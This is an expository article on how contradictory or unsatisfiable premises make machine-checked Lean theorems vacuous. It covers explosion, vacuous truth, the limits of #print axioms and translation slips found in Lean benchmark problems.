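# Contradictory and Unsatisfiable Premises in Machine-Checked Proofs

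## Why contradictory premises prove everything

A machine-checked proof is written in a formal language, with enough detail for a program called a proof checker to test every step against the rules of a logic. In Lean, Leonardo de Moura's programming language and proof assistant, the checker is a small component called the kernel. Mathematicians use such systems to check theorems, engineers use them to check software, and AI systems now write formal proofs in large numbers. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean.

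A proof checker confirms that a conclusion follows from its premises, but it does not confirm that the premises can all be true together. If they cannot, every conclusion follows from them, and so does its negation. Some premises are axioms, statements that can be used without proof anywhere in the same environment (the definitions and theorems loaded at that point). Others are hypotheses, which are assumed only within one theorem. Proofs about programs also use preconditions, which must hold when a program or function starts.

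Here is a complete Lean theorem of that sort, slightly adapted from an example in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026), which audits five collections of Lean problems.

```
theorem broken (P : Int → Prop) (x : Int)
    (h1 : x < 0) (h2 : x > 0) : P x := by
  exfalso
  omega
```

In English, the theorem is that for any property P of integers and any integer x, if x is both less than 0 and greater than 0, then x has the property P. The last two lines are the proof. The command `exfalso` replaces the goal `P x` with `False`, the formal proposition that has no proof. Then `omega`, a procedure for whole-number arithmetic, derives `False` from the contradictory hypotheses `h1` and `h2`. The proof doesn't depend on what P is, so P could be "x is prime" or "x is not prime".

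The kernel correctly accepts this theorem because the implication holds. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, acceptance gives certainty that a given proof establishes a given formal statement. It does not show that the statement expresses what its writer meant, or that anything satisfies its hypotheses.

### The derivation

Explosion, or *ex falso quodlibet* ("from the false, anything"), is the rule that any statement follows from a contradiction. It can be derived from two rules that are much easier to accept, so it doesn't have to be assumed separately. Suppose the premises include both P and not-P, and let Q be any statement.

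1. P. (A premise.)
2. P or Q. (From line 1. An "or" statement is true as soon as one side is true.)
3. Not-P. (A premise.)
4. Q. (From lines 2 and 3. One of the two holds, and it is not P.)

Line 4 follows by disjunctive syllogism. Someone who knows that the keys are in the coat or the car, and doesn't find them in the coat, uses the same reasoning to conclude that they are in the car. The encyclopedia article *Paraconsistent Logics* gives the argument with P and not-P swapped, inferring "not-P or Q" from not-P and then using P to infer Q.

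Line 4 of the argument is more open to objection than line 2. Most people who dislike the argument object first to line 2, because Q appears there from nowhere, but the two sides of an "or" need not be related. Line 4 uses not-P to rule out P, even though P is itself a premise and nobody has withdrawn it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996), no one in antiquity seems to have endorsed explosion. William of Soissons found the four-line argument in the twelfth century, logicians in Cologne attacked it in the fifteenth by rejecting the disjunctive syllogism, and explosive logic became standard only towards the end of the nineteenth. Logics that reject explosion are called "paraconsistent", but the usual proof assistants do not use them. Switching to a constructive logic does not avoid explosion, because intuitionist logic is explosive too.

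In `broken`, one small step from the premises gives both P and not-P, where P is `0 < x`. The order on the integers is asymmetric, so `x < 0` implies `not 0 < x`. Hence `h1` gives not-P, and `h2`, which is `x > 0`, is another way of writing P.

Lean reaches explosion by a shorter road. It defines ¬P as P → False, which means that a proof of ¬P is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of `False`. Given both, one applies the function:

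```
example (P Q : Prop) (yes : P) (no : ¬P) : Q :=
  False.elim (no yes)
```

The term `no yes` is a proof of `False`, and `False.elim` turns it into a proof of Q. Lean's textbook *Theorem Proving in Lean 4* calls `False.elim` the elimination rule for `False`, meaning the rule for using a proof of it. The rule is legitimate because of how Lean builds propositions. An inductive proposition comes with a list of constructors, which are the only basic ways to prove it. "P or Q" has two, one starting from a proof of P and one from a proof of Q, so anyone using a proof of "P or Q" must handle two cases. `False` has no constructors, as Lean's *Language Reference* states, so anyone using a proof of `False` has no cases to handle, and the argument by cases is complete whatever the goal is. Explosion therefore needs no special axiom. In a 2023 exchange in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive*,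 Riccardo Brasca explained that it follows from the rules of type theory, given a proposition with no constructors.

One can also write the four-line argument in Lean, but it is circular there. To get Q from "P or Q", one must handle the case where P holds, and the only way to close that case is to combine P with not-P and apply `False.elim`, which is the principle of explosion. The Lean proof therefore uses explosion to derive disjunctive syllogism, whereas the medieval argument uses disjunctive syllogism to derive explosion.

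A checker should not forbid explosion, because ordinary proofs use it to dispose of impossible cases. Whether its use is a problem depends on which assumptions were used to prove `False`. For example, the Lean reference has a small program that returns a text for a number n. The first branches handle n below 11, n above 13 and n odd. Only 12 remains, so a further branch for "n is not 12" can never run, and the programmer fills it with `False.elim` and a proof that the branch's assumptions conflict. That contradiction is confined to one branch and leaves the rest of the program unaffected. In `broken`, the contradiction is in the hypotheses of the theorem itself, so it is present before any case distinction.

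### Vacuous truth

The same result follows from looking only at truth, without considering proofs. Lovett Software's *Advanced proposition world*, a Lean teaching page, explains that "P and not-P" implies any Q because the left-hand side is false. This explanation depends on how logic treats "if".

| A | B | if A then B |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
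| false | false | true |

General statements require the two bottom rows, which strike most newcomers as arbitrary. For example, nobody disputes that "for every whole number n, if n > 2 then n > 1". This statement covers n = 5, where both parts are true, n = 2, where the first part is false and the second true, and n = 0, where both are false. The general statement is true only if each of these instances is true, so the first, third and fourth rows must be marked true. Only a number above 2 but not above 1, the case in the second row, would refute it.

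An implication whose first part is always false is always true. "Every x in the set S has property P" is short for "for every x, if x is in S, then x has P", and when S is empty the first part is false for every x. So "every integer that is both negative and positive is prime" and "every integer that is both negative and positive is composite" are both true. They would contradict each other only if such an integer existed. A statement that is true only for this reason is vacuously true, and a theorem whose hypotheses can never all hold is a vacuous theorem.

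Lean has empty types as well as empty sets. `Fin n` is the type of natural numbers below n, so `Fin 0` has no members, and any statement about all of its members is true. Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote a check that flags such statements. But existence claims about `Fin 0`, such as "some member of `Fin 0` is prime", are false. A vacuous theorem can still have an existence claim as its conclusion, because contradictory premises prove those too.

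### Consistency, satisfiability and models

There are two ways to say that premises are in order, and they belong to different halves of logic.

Premises are inconsistent if a contradiction can be derived from them, and consistent otherwise. In an explosive logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so premises are consistent exactly when at least one statement cannot be derived from them. In Lean, the natural way to show that premises are inconsistent is to derive `False` from them.

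The second is about interpretations. A model of a premise set is an assignment of objects and values that makes every premise true, and premises with at least one model are satisfiable. For example, the premises "x < y" and "y < z" have a model in the integers with x = 1, y = 2 and z = 3. Premises entail a conclusion when every interpretation that makes the premises true also makes the conclusion true. Logic notes from Harvey Mudd College connect satisfiability to explosion with the lemma that premises are satisfiable exactly when they do not entail falsum, the statement that is false under every interpretation. If a model exists, it makes the premises true and falsum false, so the entailment fails. Conversely, if the entailment fails, some interpretation makes the premises true, and that interpretation is a model.

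Whether premises contradict each other depends on which background assumptions count as premises. On their own, "x < 0" and "0 < x" have a model, since both are true if < means "differs from" and x is 5. The conflict in `broken` appears only when the premises include the laws of order on the integers. A satisfiability check therefore has to cover the hypotheses together with everything they depend on. In practice Lean fixes the meaning of <, and the question about one theorem becomes whether there is a witness, a concrete example that satisfies all its hypotheses. For "x < 0 and x > −5", −1 is a witness.

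Two theorems relate derivations to interpretations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) sets out both for first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "or", "not", "if", "all" and "some" over individual objects. An argument is valid if no interpretation makes its premises true and its conclusion false. Soundness is the theorem that every derivable argument is valid. Completeness is the converse, that every valid argument is derivable.

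Soundness implies that premises with a model are consistent. If they also yielded a contradiction, that contradiction would be true in the model, which is impossible. Completeness implies the converse, that consistent premises have a model. Suppose the premises have no model. Then no interpretation makes them all true and a contradiction false, so the argument from the premises to the contradiction is vacuously valid. By completeness, the contradiction can be derived from the premises, so they are inconsistent.

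In first-order logic, deriving a contradiction from the premises shows that they are inconsistent, and finding a model that satisfies them all shows that they are consistent. Failing to find either leaves the question open. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, there is no general algorithm for deciding logical falsehood, and a search that has found no contradiction after an hour may still find one if it runs longer.

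Lean's logic is a dependent type theory, which is richer than first-order logic, so the completeness theorem cannot be assumed to carry over. The useful half still holds, which is that premises with a model are consistent. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a large application of this. Con-leche, a new kernel that Claude wrote under the supervision of Joachim Breitner, comes with a proof that every environment it accepts has a model in set theory. The proof assumes that the set theory is consistent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because every model is built inside some theory.

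### How far the damage spreads

All inconsistent premises prove everything, but not everywhere. How much a contradiction ruins depends on where it sits.

A contradictory premise does the most harm as an axiom. Lean's textbook proves 1 = 0 in two lines by declaring an axiom named `unsound` that states `False`, then applying `False.elim` to it. Every later theorem in the same environment can use the axiom, and so can every file that imports it. A person or an automated search may use it without noticing, since a real inconsistent axiom seldom has a name like `unsound`. Proofs that don't depend on the axiom, directly or through an earlier theorem, are unaffected. An axiom can also spoil a result without being inconsistent. One that Ammanamanchi and colleagues found in a benchmark states, correctly, that −a/(1 + a) > −1 whenever a > −1. But if an axiom states the very thing to be proved, a solver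 can cite it instead of proving anything.

A theorem with contradictory hypotheses does not make the rest of the library inconsistent. To apply `broken` to the number 7, someone would have to prove both 7 < 0 and 7 > 0, and 7 < 0 has no proof in a consistent environment. The library would remain consistent even if it included a second theorem with the same hypotheses and the conclusion "not P x". Another theorem can use `broken` by assuming the same impossible hypotheses, but then it is vacuous too. The usual harm is that someone reads the conclusion, sees that the proof passed and overlooks that the theorem covers no cases.

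An impossible precondition makes a program's guarantee vacuous, just as contradictory hypotheses make a theorem vacuous. For example, if a sorting function requires its input to be both empty and non-empty, a proof that its output is sorted doesn't apply to any run of the function.

### Faults that resemble it

Three other faults also leave a reader with an accepted proof and a claim that nobody should rely on, but they need different remedies.

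A bug in the checker can let it accept an invalid proof even when the logic is sound and the premises are fine. For example, the Lean kernel once skipped a type check and accepted a proof of `False`. De Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) classes this as an error in the implementation, not in Lean's theory. The remedy is to improve the checker or use several. De Moura reports that Lean now ships with four additional kernels and that one command rechecks a development with all of them. Better checkers don't catch contradictory hypotheses, however. Every correct kernel, including con-leche, accepts `broken` because the implication is true in any model of the integers.

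Premises can also be satisfiable but false of the world. Suppose an engineer proves a footbridge safe for 200 people on the hypothesis that each cable bears 50 kilonewtons, and the contractor installs cables that bear 30. The hypothesis has a model, a bridge with the stronger cables, and the theorem is informative about such bridges but does not apply to this one. Testing the cables would reveal the problem, but reasoning alone would not. Contradictory premises are different because no bridge could satisfy them, and the fault can be found by reasoning alone.

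This boundary is less firm in pure mathematics, where many theorems assume an unproved conjecture. If someone later refutes the conjecture from the axioms, then it was always inconsistent with them, and every theorem that assumed it was vacuous, though no one knew this at the time.

The remaining fault is a conclusion that is too weak. Problem 6 of the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad requires proving an inequality about the sides of a triangle and determining when equality holds. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found widely used Lean versions that contain only the inequality. Triangles exist, so the hypotheses are satisfiable and the theorem has content, but it covers less than the original problem. The same fault occurs in research. Of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code that Xena discusses, around 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. One of those papers announces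 a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had presented the files only as code to accompany the papers, and Xena calls the corollary an impressive achievement in its own right.

Contradictory hypotheses and weak conclusions make a proof easier to find, whereas other mistakes make it impossible. Xena gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that mistakenly allows zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false, and no proof of it will compile. A failed proof attempt gives a fair chance to catch such an error, and a successful one is real evidence that the error is absent. Xena relies on this reasoning for the computer-checked classification of finite simple groups by the company Axiom Math, where the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions and the strongest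 evidence that they are right is that the proof succeeded. The argument has some force there because finite simple groups plainly exist, but it has none for a theorem whose hypotheses nobody has seen satisfied, since the proof would also have succeeded if those hypotheses were contradictory.

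## Where a formal statement keeps its premises and how they come to conflict

To find out whether a checked theorem covers any cases, a reader must first list everything it assumes. The text of a Lean theorem, from its name to its conclusion, contains only some of these premises. Others are at the top of the file, inside the definition of a type, or in an imported file.

```
structure Account where
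  balance : Int
  pos : 0 < balance

variable (a : Account)

theorem surplus (h : a.balance = 0) : a.balance = 1000 := by
  have := a.pos
  omega
```

The theorem's only explicit hypothesis is that the balance is 0. But an `Account` in this file is a number together with a proof that the number is positive, so the premises include both "0 < balance" and "balance = 0". From these, `omega` can derive any arithmetical conclusion.

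| Where the premise sits | Example | Does `#print axioms` list it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis of the theorem | `(h : x < 0)` | no |
| Variable declared earlier in the file | `variable (a : Account)` | no |
| Type-class instance | `[Group G]` | no |
| Field of a structure | `pos : 0 < balance` | no |
| Condition inside a definition | what "periodic" means | no |
| Custom axiom | `axiom T10 : ...` | yes, if the proof uses it |
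| Unfinished proof | `sorry` | yes, as `sorryAx`, if the proof uses it |

Lean adds a variable from the top of the file to every later theorem that mentions it. If the variable is a type, Lean also adds the instances declared for it, whether or not the theorem needs them. When the auto-implicit option is on, Lean also turns any undeclared name in a statement into a variable, and the theorem then covers every value of it. A misspelt name can therefore go unnoticed, so Ammanamanchi and colleagues advise benchmark writers to switch the option off.

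A type class is a bundle of operations and laws, and `[Group G]` is the assumption that G obeys the laws of a group. Instances can conflict just as hypotheses can. `[Subsingleton G]` means that G has at most one element and `[Nontrivial G]` means at least two, so a theorem that assumes both applies to no G. An instance can also assume nothing. In *LEAN-GAP*, a set of 430 graduate algebra problems in Lean, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) warn of translations that compile although they contain an empty type class or a placeholder hypothesis `(h : True)`. If a translator writes "G is simple" as an empty class, the theorem appears to be about simple groups but is actually about all groups. This fault is the opposite of a contradiction, but it is just as hard to see from the statement.

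Fields of library structures are easy to overlook because nobody working on the problem wrote them. Liu (2025) announced *CombiBench*, a benchmark of 100 combinatorics problems, to the Lean community, and Jason Rute replied by pointing out errors in the first few. One problem, from the 2015 Baltic Way contest, has a hypothesis that all members of a board are connected in a graph. The Lean version required this of every pair of members, including a member paired with herself. This contradicts a field of the simple graph structure in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, which forbids a vertex from being adjacent to itself. The conclusion has the same mistake, so it is also impossible, and Rute pointed out that the theorem can only be proved from the contradiction.

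Definitions can change a premise without adding a visible condition. In the same discussion, Joseph Myers noted that Mathlib's distance on `ℝ × ℝ` is not the Euclidean one but the larger of the two coordinate differences, so the distance from (0, 0) to (1, 2) is 2, not √5. Myers found this mistake in the Lean version of Problem 4 of the 2018 International Mathematical Olympiad, which concerns points with whole-number coordinates and the distance √5. Under Mathlib's definition, the distance between such points is always a whole number. A rule that no two of them may be √5 apart therefore has no effect, and a hypothesis that two of them are √5 apart would be contradictory.

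Two commands help a reader list the premises. `#check @surplus` prints the full type of the theorem, `∀ (a : Account), a.balance = 0 → a.balance = 1000`, including every variable and instance. `#print Account` shows the fields of `Account`. Beyond that, a reader has to follow the definitions by hand, including those in the library.

### What #print axioms reports

Lean can list the premises in the last two rows of the table. The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists the axioms behind its proof, including, according to Lean's reference manual, those the proof uses only through other proofs. `Lean.collectAxioms` gives the same information to a program, so a project can check it at every build.

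Lean has seven standard axioms, and ordinary mathematics uses three of them. `propext` makes equivalent propositions equal, `Classical.choice` picks an element from any non-empty type, and `Quot.sound` makes related elements equal once they are grouped into classes. Ideally, a theorem's axiom list contains only these names. The name `sorryAx` means that the theorem's proof, or one it depends on, contains `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof. `Lean.ofReduceBool` means that a proof relied on the result of compiled code. This is riskier, since Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that compiler bugs have produced proofs of `False`. Any name outside the standard seven belongs to a custom axiom, and the reader should look up what it asserts.

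The command examines the written proof, not the logical content of the theorem, so a different proof of the same theorem could give a different list of axioms. *Can you prove that a proof doesn’t use a specific axiom?* (2026) gives two examples. Lean prints no axioms for the theorem that addition of natural numbers is commutative, but it prints all three mathematical axioms for a proof of "P or not P" by cases.

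The next example shows what the command misses.

```
theorem foo (h : 1 = 2) : 3 = 4 := absurd h (by decide)
#print axioms foo     -- no axioms

theorem claim : 1 = 2 := sorry
theorem bar : 3 = 4 := absurd claim (by decide)
#print axioms bar     -- sorryAx
```

Both `foo` and `bar` derive 3 = 4 from 1 = 2. In `bar`, 1 = 2 comes from the environment, and the command reports the gap. In `foo`, 1 = 2 is an input that anyone applying the theorem must supply. The proof of `foo` is complete and uses no axiom, so the command has no gap to report. A clean list rules out custom axioms and unfinished proofs, but it does not cover the first five rows of the table.

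Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) write in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* that `Lean.collectAxioms` detects only axiom declarations, so other checks and mathematical review have to catch assumptions stated as hypotheses. They draw on a project in which their AI agents wrote 126,367 lines of Lean in 63 days to prove one component of MIP\* = RE, a theorem about what a referee can verify by questioning two provers who share quantum entanglement.

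Their records contain a real counterpart of `foo` and `bar`. On 15 April 2026 the project accepted a theorem from the classical theory with `sorry` in its proof. An automated tracker detected `sorryAx` among the axioms, and the project withdrew the theorem the same day. The theorem returned a day later in a conditional form, with the unproved part as an explicit hypothesis. Nobody had proved anything more, but `sorryAx` was gone from the axiom list, so anyone reading only the list would have seen apparent progress. The conditional form recorded the gap honestly, and the finished main theorem does not depend on that result.

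Structures hid larger assumptions. In a draft from 12 April, the main theorem took an argument of type `MainFormalBridgePackage`, a structure whose field was the theorem's conclusion. The whole proof consisted of reading off that field, so the draft established only that the conclusion implies itself. At the end of April, the code for this part of the project contained a single `sorry`, yet 114 of the 283 statements in its plan were not fully formalized. When the agents restored the intended statements in May, the number of `sorry` placeholders rose to ten before it fell to zero. Moving an unproved step into a hypothesis removes it from both the placeholder count and the axiom list, so neither is a reliable measure of what remains unproved.

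A lemma about optimization in the project assumed that a certain matrix Z is at least as large as the identity matrix, which is false in general. Lu and colleagues give a one-dimensional counterexample, where matrices are just numbers and the optimal Z is 1/2. The assumption would require 1/2 to be at least 1, so the lemma gives no information about that case. Its premises can hold for other inputs, so it is not vacuous as a whole. The repaired proof does not use the assumption.

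At the end, the project ran its axiom checks over hundreds of declarations, and people read the main theorem together with all the definitions it depends on. To make that reading easier for outsiders, a script copied the statement and those definitions into a single file that imports only Mathlib. For a large development, such a file is the practical way to present the inventory.

### An axiom about every T

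Custom axioms appear in the list, but a reader still has to work out what they assert. ProverBench is a benchmark of 325 Lean problems from the AI company DeepSeek. In *ProverBench*, Rute (2025) started a public discussion of the benchmark's quality, and Alex Meiburg soon found the following problem. Let T be a linear function from pairs of integers to integers with T(1, 0) = 3 and T(0, 1) = −5. Prove that T(x, y) = 3x − 5y. This follows easily from linearity, since T(x, y) = x·T(1, 0) + y·T(0, 1). The Lean version, slightly adapted, is below, where `→+` denotes functions that preserve addition.

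```
variable (T : ℤ × ℤ →+ ℤ)

-- meant as the value of T at the first unit vector
axiom T10 : T (1, 0) = 3
-- meant as the value of T at the second unit vector
axiom T01 : T (0, 1) = -5

lemma T_formula (x y : ℤ) : T (x, y) = 3 * x - 5 * y := by
  sorry
```

The `variable` command in the first line tells Lean to add T as an argument to each later declaration that mentions T, including the axioms. It does not create a single function for the axioms to describe, although it looks as if it does. The command `#check @T10` would have shown `∀ (T : ℤ × ℤ →+ ℤ), T (1, 0) = 3`, which means that every additive function sends (1, 0) to 3.

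The zero map is additive and sends (1, 0) to 0. Eric Wieser turned this into a proof of `False` with a single command.

```
lemma oops : False := by
  cases T10 0
```

`T10 0` is the axiom applied to the zero map. It gives a proof of 0 = 3, from which `cases` derives `False`. The second axiom is not needed, and it is also inconsistent on its own because it implies 0 = −5.

Even an honest solver has to use these axioms. Without them the lemma is false, because it also covers the zero map. The intended proof uses T(1, 0) = 3 and T(0, 1) = −5, so it depends on custom axioms just as the one-line trick does. `#print axioms` can show that dependence but not the solver's intention. Assuming the two equations as hypotheses of the lemma fixes the problem.

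```
lemma T_formula (T : ℤ × ℤ →+ ℤ)
    (h10 : T (1, 0) = 3) (h01 : T (0, 1) = -5) :
    ∀ x y : ℤ, T (x, y) = 3 * x - 5 * y := by
  sorry
```

The equations now restrict T instead of describing all functions. The map that sends (x, y) to 3x − 5y satisfies both, and the theorem does not apply to the zero map.

Meiburg found the word `axiom` in roughly a third of the benchmark. Thomas Zhu suggested this is partly because, when a problem has parts (a) and (b), the dataset states (a) as a theorem and then again as an axiom that the solver may use for (b). Making (a) a hypothesis of (b) would serve the same purpose and confine any mistake to that theorem.

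Leaving an earlier part unfinished has a similar effect to declaring it as an axiom. If a file states part (a) and ends it with `sorry`, later proofs in the file can cite part (a) as if it were proved. If part (a) is false, everything after it becomes provable. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend the keyword `proof_wanted` for open problems because it lets Lean check that a statement is well-formed without letting later proofs cite it.

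### The recurring mistakes

Most contradictory premises come from ordinary slips of translation. The same slip can make a theorem impossible to prove if it affects the conclusion, or trivial to prove if it affects a hypothesis. A benchmark problem that Ammanamanchi and colleagues discuss defines P = t² − 12t + 180 for a day t between 1 and 6 and asks on which day P is 160. The answer is day 2, since 4 − 24 + 180 = 160. The Lean version uses natural numbers, where 4 − 24 is 0, so P is 180 on day 2 and on every other day in the range. The translation's conclusion is "P = 160 if and only if t = 2", which is false, so no solver can prove it. If the translator had made P = 160 a hypothesis instead, no t would satisfy it, and every conclusion would follow.

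Natural-number arithmetic is behind many such cases. In Lean, subtraction on natural numbers stops at 0 and division rounds down. Lean's *Natural numbers* gives the examples 5 − 10 = 0 and 10 / 4 = 2. The results can look reasonable. One problem in the benchmark FormalMath compares the set M of numbers a² + 1 with the set N of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive. Since b² − 4b + 5 equals (b − 2)² + 1, N contains all of M and also the number 1, which comes from b = 2. With truncated subtraction, b = 1, 2, 3 and 4 all give 5, so N becomes 5, 10, 17 and so on. M still contains 2, so the inclusion is reversed and a statement that is true on paper becomes false in Lean.

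Division causes the same trouble. The smallest whole number n with 1/2 < n/9 is 5. In natural-number arithmetic, 1/2 is 0, and n/9 is 0 until n reaches 9, so the smallest n becomes 9. In mathd_algebra_275, a problem from the benchmark miniF2F, an exponent of 1/4 becomes 0 in this way and makes the hypothesis contradictory.

Lean functions must return something for every input, so over the real numbers Mathlib assigns the value 0 to 1/0, the square root of a negative number and the logarithm of 0. Wayne explains in *divide by zero* that this convention is consistent, though newcomers tend to suspect that 1/0 = 0 is itself a contradiction. The usual laws of division apply only to nonzero divisors, so they are compatible with any value for 1/0. The conflict arises when someone writes down a textbook law and forgets the condition that the divisor is nonzero. For example, the hypothesis "x · (1/x)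 = 1 for every real x" implies 0 = 1, because at x = 0 the left side is 0 · 0.

In the ProverBench discussion, Myers described a convention for translating statements that contain functions with restricted domains. If such a function appears in a hypothesis, the translator adds a hypothesis that its argument lies in the domain. If it appears in the conclusion, proving that its argument lies in the domain becomes part of the task. The translator may leave out either addition when it is obvious.

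Boundary cases cause contradictions because informal mathematics often excludes them with a single word. A FormalMath problem concerns a sequence in which, for every positive n, the terms a_d over all divisors d of n add up to 2ⁿ. The solver must show that n divides a_n. Such a sequence exists and begins 2, 2, 6. The Lean hypothesis states the same equation for every natural number n, including 0. Every number divides 0, so 0 has infinitely many divisors, and Mathlib uses the empty set as a default. The sum over the empty set is 0 and 2⁰ is 1, so the hypothesis implies 0 = 1, and a solver can prove the theorem without reasoning about divisibility. Adding `0 < n` to both the hypothesis and the conclusion fixes the statement. If only the hypothesis had this condition, a₀ could be any number, but the conclusion at n = 0 would still require that 0 divides a₀, which holds only if a₀ is 0.

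Published research contains such cases too. The theorem that Lu and colleagues formalized has a condition on a number k that allows k = 0 in one special case. The error bound contains the factor k², so at k = 0 the theorem implies exact agreement. A strategy that answers 0 at one point and 1 at another is a counterexample. The mistake made the theorem false rather than vacuous, and the search for a proof exposed it. The corrected theorem requires 0 < k.

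The axioms for T are wrong because they make a statement about all objects where the writer meant one. Auto-implicit variables can cause the same mistake. Another ProverBench problem is to show that 4kxy − 1 never divides xᵐ + yⁿ for positive integers. The Lean version assumes that some z equals xᵐ + yⁿ and concludes that 4kxy − 1 does not divide z. But the first z exists only inside the hypothesis. Lean treats the z in the conclusion as a new variable, so the theorem covers every positive integer z. Niels Voss set x, y, k, m and n to 1 and z to 3. Then 4kxy − 1 is 3, which divides z, although xᵐ + yⁿ is 2.

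Index errors arise because mathematicians usually count from 1 and Lean counts from 0. One ProverBench problem concerns the product of k² + 1 for k from 1 to p − 1, where p is prime. If p ≡ 3 (mod 4), the product should be congruent to 4 modulo p. The Lean version lets k run from 0 to p − 2. For p = 7, this adds a factor of 1 and drops a factor of 37, so the product is congruent to 2 instead of the required 4.

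A shifted index can make a hypothesis contradictory. Suppose a textbook defines a sequence by a_i = a_(i−1) + 1 for i ≥ 1, and a translator states the equation for every natural number i. At i = 0, truncated subtraction makes i − 1 equal to 0, so the equation becomes a₀ = a₀ + 1.

Sometimes the translation is faithful and the error is in the source. One problem that Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite asks for quadratics f(x) = ax² + bx + c with positive integers a, b and c, and primes p < q, such that f(p) = f(q) = 17 and f(p + q) = 47. Subtracting f(p) from f(q) and dividing by q − p gives a(p + q) + b = 0, so b must be negative and no such quadratic exists. If b may be negative, 5x² − 25x + 47 works with the primes 2 and 3, so the source probably should not have required b to be positive. The Lean version puts the conditions into a set and asserts that the product over this set ends in 71.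 The set is empty and an empty product is 1, so the statement is false. If the conditions had been hypotheses instead, the statement would have been vacuously true. Comparing the Lean code with the English text would not have revealed the problem, since both contain the same impossible conditions.

### A word with period 0

In an earlier version of CombiBench, a boundary case and a library definition together produced a contradiction in the formal statement of problem C6 from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist. Let n be a positive integer, and let W be an infinite periodic word in the letters a and b whose minimal period N is greater than 2ⁿ. A finite non-empty word U is "ubiquitous" if Ua, Ub, aU and bU all appear in W. The task is to prove that at least n ubiquitous words exist.

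In Lean, W is a function from the integers to a type with two elements. These are the premises.

```
(W : ℤ → Fin 2) (n : ℕ+) (N : ℕ)
(hN  : 2 ^ n.1 < N)
(hW  : Function.Periodic W N)
(hW' : ∀ N' < N, ¬ Function.Periodic W N')
```

`hN` gives the lower bound on N, and `hW` states that W repeats after N letters. `hW'` is meant to express that N is the minimal period, by ruling out every smaller number as a period. In Mathlib, `Function.Periodic W c` means that W(x + c) = W(x) for every x. For c = 0 this becomes W(x + 0) = W(x), which holds for every word. Mathematicians use "smallest period" to mean the smallest positive one, but the variable N' ranges over all natural numbers below N, including 0.

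By `hN`, N is greater than a natural number, so 0 < N. Hence `hW'` applies to N' = 0 and implies that 0 is not a period of W. But 0 is a period of W, so the premises contradict each other. Ammanamanchi and colleagues print a model-generated proof along these lines, and a shorter version looks like this.

```
example (W : ℤ → Fin 2) (n : ℕ+) (N : ℕ)
    (hN : 2 ^ n.1 < N)
    (hW' : ∀ N' < N, ¬ Function.Periodic W N') : False := by
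  have hpos : 0 < N := Nat.zero_lt_of_lt hN
  have h0 : Function.Periodic W (0 : ℕ) := by
    simp [Function.Periodic]
  exact hW' 0 hpos h0
```

The example leaves out `hW` because the derivation works for any word W, whether or not it has period N. The derivation needs both remaining hypotheses. Without `hN`, N could be 0, and `hW'` would hold because no natural number is less than 0. Without `hW'`, any word with a long enough period would satisfy the other premises. Neither hypothesis is faulty by itself, which is one reason a reviewer who checks them one at a time can miss the conflict.

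The corrected hypothesis excludes 0.

```
(hW' : ∀ N', 0 < N' → N' < N → ¬ Function.Periodic W N')
```

With this change, the premises can all hold together, for example when n = 1 and W repeats the letters aab forever. The period of W is 3, which is greater than 2¹, and neither 1 nor 2 is a period. The conclusion also holds, since for U = a the words aa, ab and ba all appear in W. A solver now has to find n ubiquitous words, whereas before the correction it could pass this problem without any combinatorics.

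### An increasing sequence that returns to its start

Another contradiction comes from a notational convention. In one olympiad problem, the goal is to prove an inequality for positive real numbers a₁ < a₂ < ⋯ < aₙ, with the convention a_(n+1) = a₁. With this convention, the numbers can be treated as a circle, so that the last one also has a neighbour to its right. The extra term is a second name for a₁ and is not part of the increasing list.

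Ammanamanchi and colleagues use the Lean translation as a model case of contradictory premises.

```
{n : Nat} (a : Fin (n + 1) → Real)
(ha : StrictMono a) (han : a n = a 0)
```

The sequence now has n + 1 terms, numbered from 0 to n, and `ha` requires all of them, including the extra one, to be strictly increasing. For n = 2 the premises are a₀ < a₁ < a₂ and a₂ = a₀, which give a₀ < a₀. The same contradiction follows for every n ≥ 1.

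The premises do not conflict when n = 0. The sequence then has only one term, so there are no two terms to compare, and the equation reads a₀ = a₀. The premises are therefore satisfiable, and a search for a witness could succeed with a one-term sequence. Nobody who set or solved the problem had that case in mind, so a witness is reassuring only if it belongs to the cases the theorem is meant to cover.

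The repair is to drop `han` and rely on addition in `Fin (n + 1)`, which wraps around so that the index after n is 0. A translator can then declare the terms a₀ to aₙ strictly increasing and write `a (i + 1)` for the right-hand neighbour of `a i`. When `i` is n, this expression returns a₀ without any hypothesis that equates two different terms.

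## Trying to derive a contradiction from the premises

A reader has to understand the notation to notice the conflict in the increasing sequence, but a program can search for such conflicts without interpreting the theorem. It keeps the hypotheses, replaces the conclusion with `False`, and runs a prover on the result. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for reviewing Lean statements that automatically runs this test on every theorem. One of the paper's examples assumes n < 3 and 5 < n, and its test version looks like this.

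```
example (n : Nat) (h1 : n < 3) (h2 : 5 < n) : False := by
  omega
```

`omega` proves it at once, so every theorem with these hypotheses is vacuous.

A proof of `False` shows that the premises are inconsistent, but the hypotheses may not be the cause. In a file that contains the axiom `T10` from ProverBench, the test would succeed on every theorem, whatever its hypotheses. Running `#print axioms` on the test proof would show that it depends on `T10`.

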